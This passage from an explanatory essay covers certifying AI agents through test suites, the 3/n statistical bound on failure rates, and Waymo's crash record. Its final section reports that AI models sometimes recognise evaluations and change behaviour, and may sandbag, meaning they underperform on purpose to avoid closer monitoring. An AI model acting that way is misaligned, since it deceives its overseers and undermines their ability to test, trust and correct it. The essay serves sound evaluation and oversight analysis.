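| The same, plus invented users and types of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| The role and industry, plus passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The role and industry, plus the structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The ontology covered significantly more requirements than the invented users did, and this result held when two other models wrote the scenarios. The ontology's advantage over the other two methods was not statistically significant, and it didn't catch more faults. A company that already has its regulations in plain text may therefore gain little coverage by building an ontology.

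The framework also requires tests to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations. The best method covered about half, and no agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate required for approval. Tuan and Sanyal describe their pass thresholds as illustrative. They also acknowledge that one author designed both the ontology and the checklist, and that Claude Sonnet 4 judged scenarios it had written. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. The certificate is clearly designed, but the pilot doesn't show that an agent holding one would be safe.

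A pass rate also gives every failure the same weight. An agent could tell a customer about a suspicious-activity report in one scenario out of a hundred and still be Approved, although the envelope forbids this in every run. Certifiers could avoid this by rejecting any agent that breaches a safety property even once.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the shop's agent completes n test conversations without a serious mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

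(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The bound is the highest rate that is reasonably plausible given the clean record, and the true rate may be much lower.

| Clean conversations | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow at 300 conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 30 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 3 a day |
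| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 2 a week |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | About 1 a month |

To support its claim of fewer than one serious mistake in 10,000 conversations, the shop needs about 30,000 conversations without a serious mistake, or 100 days of normal business. If one serious mistake occurs, it needs about 47,000 conversations in total.

Tuan and Sanyal's test suites had 30 scenarios each. An agent could fail one scenario in a suite, be Approved with a score of 97%, and still have a true failure rate of up to 15% on such scenarios. The scenarios target regulations and attacks, so the score also wouldn't estimate how often the agent fails with ordinary customers.

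The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use. If the shop took 300 old complaints and reworded each one 100 times, the resulting 30,000 tests might provide little more evidence than 300 would. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank, in a trial where its decisions had no effect. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a rule for converting names dropped Vietnamese accents. Thousands of tests with unaccented names would not have revealed the fault.

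A new model version weakens the evidence because the shop tested a different system. Running both versions on a smaller set of conversations isn't enough to keep the old results. The new version's failure rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus the rate at which the new version fails where the old one succeeds. If the shop compares them on 3,000 conversations and finds no new failures, that second rate could still be as high as 0.1%, ten times the rate the shop wants to claim. This is no better than testing the new version alone on 3,000 conversations. The old results help only if the shop has another reason to think the versions behave alike, such as a supplier's evidence that the change was minor.

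Widening the domain causes a similar problem. If the shop lets the agent handle foreign orders and these make up 5% of conversations, a 2% failure rate on them would add 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. The 30,000 domestic conversations would not reveal these failures.

### Waymo's record

Driverless taxis have produced evidence on a sufficient scale. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles in five areas without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have been over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and 58 for the human drivers.

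At the human rate, one such crash happens roughly every 4.7 million miles. By the same 3/n rule, a company would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that its cars do better. Waymo has driven nearly 20 times that distance. Its total is growing quickly, from just over 220 million miles three months earlier (Waymo, 2026).

Outsiders have checked part of the record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of the miles, from 2021 to 2024. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that, for crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Companies must report minor bumps that a driver would ignore, so the researchers had to decide which incidents to count. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes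 reported for automated vehicles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

The results also varied by city. ConsumerAffairs reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. All of these cars were Level 4, so the level would not have predicted the difference. Jacobs adds that the cars mostly used slower streets, and that the human average includes drunk and tired drivers. Waymo has itself compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets. A strong record on those streets is little evidence of how the cars perform on freeways, from which California barred them in November.

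The shop and its auditors lack most of what made this comparison possible. The Institute could calculate a crash rate only because Waymo volunteers its mileage, which other companies don't have to disclose. If an agent developer published its incidents but not its number of conversations, outsiders couldn't calculate a rate. Researchers can also use police reports and traffic data to compare Waymo with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a 2025 journal study, matched the two by vehicle type, road type and location. Nobody keeps public statistics on how often shop employees refund the wrong customer, so the shop would first have to measure how often its own staff do.

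### When a model suspects a test

Even 30,000 well-chosen tests may mislead if the agent behaves differently during them. Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company thinks that models may notice more often than researchers can detect. A model could also "sandbag", or deliberately perform worse on a test, for instance to avoid closer monitoring. Based on its own tests of unreleased models, the UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

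More tests don't solve this problem. The 3/n rule bounds the failure rate only in conversations like the tested ones. If the agent behaves more carefully when a conversation looks like a test, real conversations are not like the tested ones, and further tests only measure more precisely how it behaves when tested.

Cars can have this problem too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers had written this behaviour into the software, where investigators could look for it. But a language model can learn to detect tests without being programmed to, so an inspector has no equivalent line of code to find.

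Developers can make tests more realistic. Anthropic has built some from records of real internal use, but it acknowledges that its methods for measuring whether a model suspects it is being tested are imperfect. An auditor can also collect evidence from ordinary use, as the emissions researchers did. The shop could let an outsider check a random sample of finished conversations, chosen afterwards so that the agent could not tell which ones would be checked. Checking for rare mistakes this way would be slow. If the auditor read 30 of the shop's 300 conversations a day, reading 30,000 would take 1,000 days, and the shop would probably have changed the model by then.

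The payment service's $100 limit doesn't have this problem, because it works the same way whether or not the model suspects a test.
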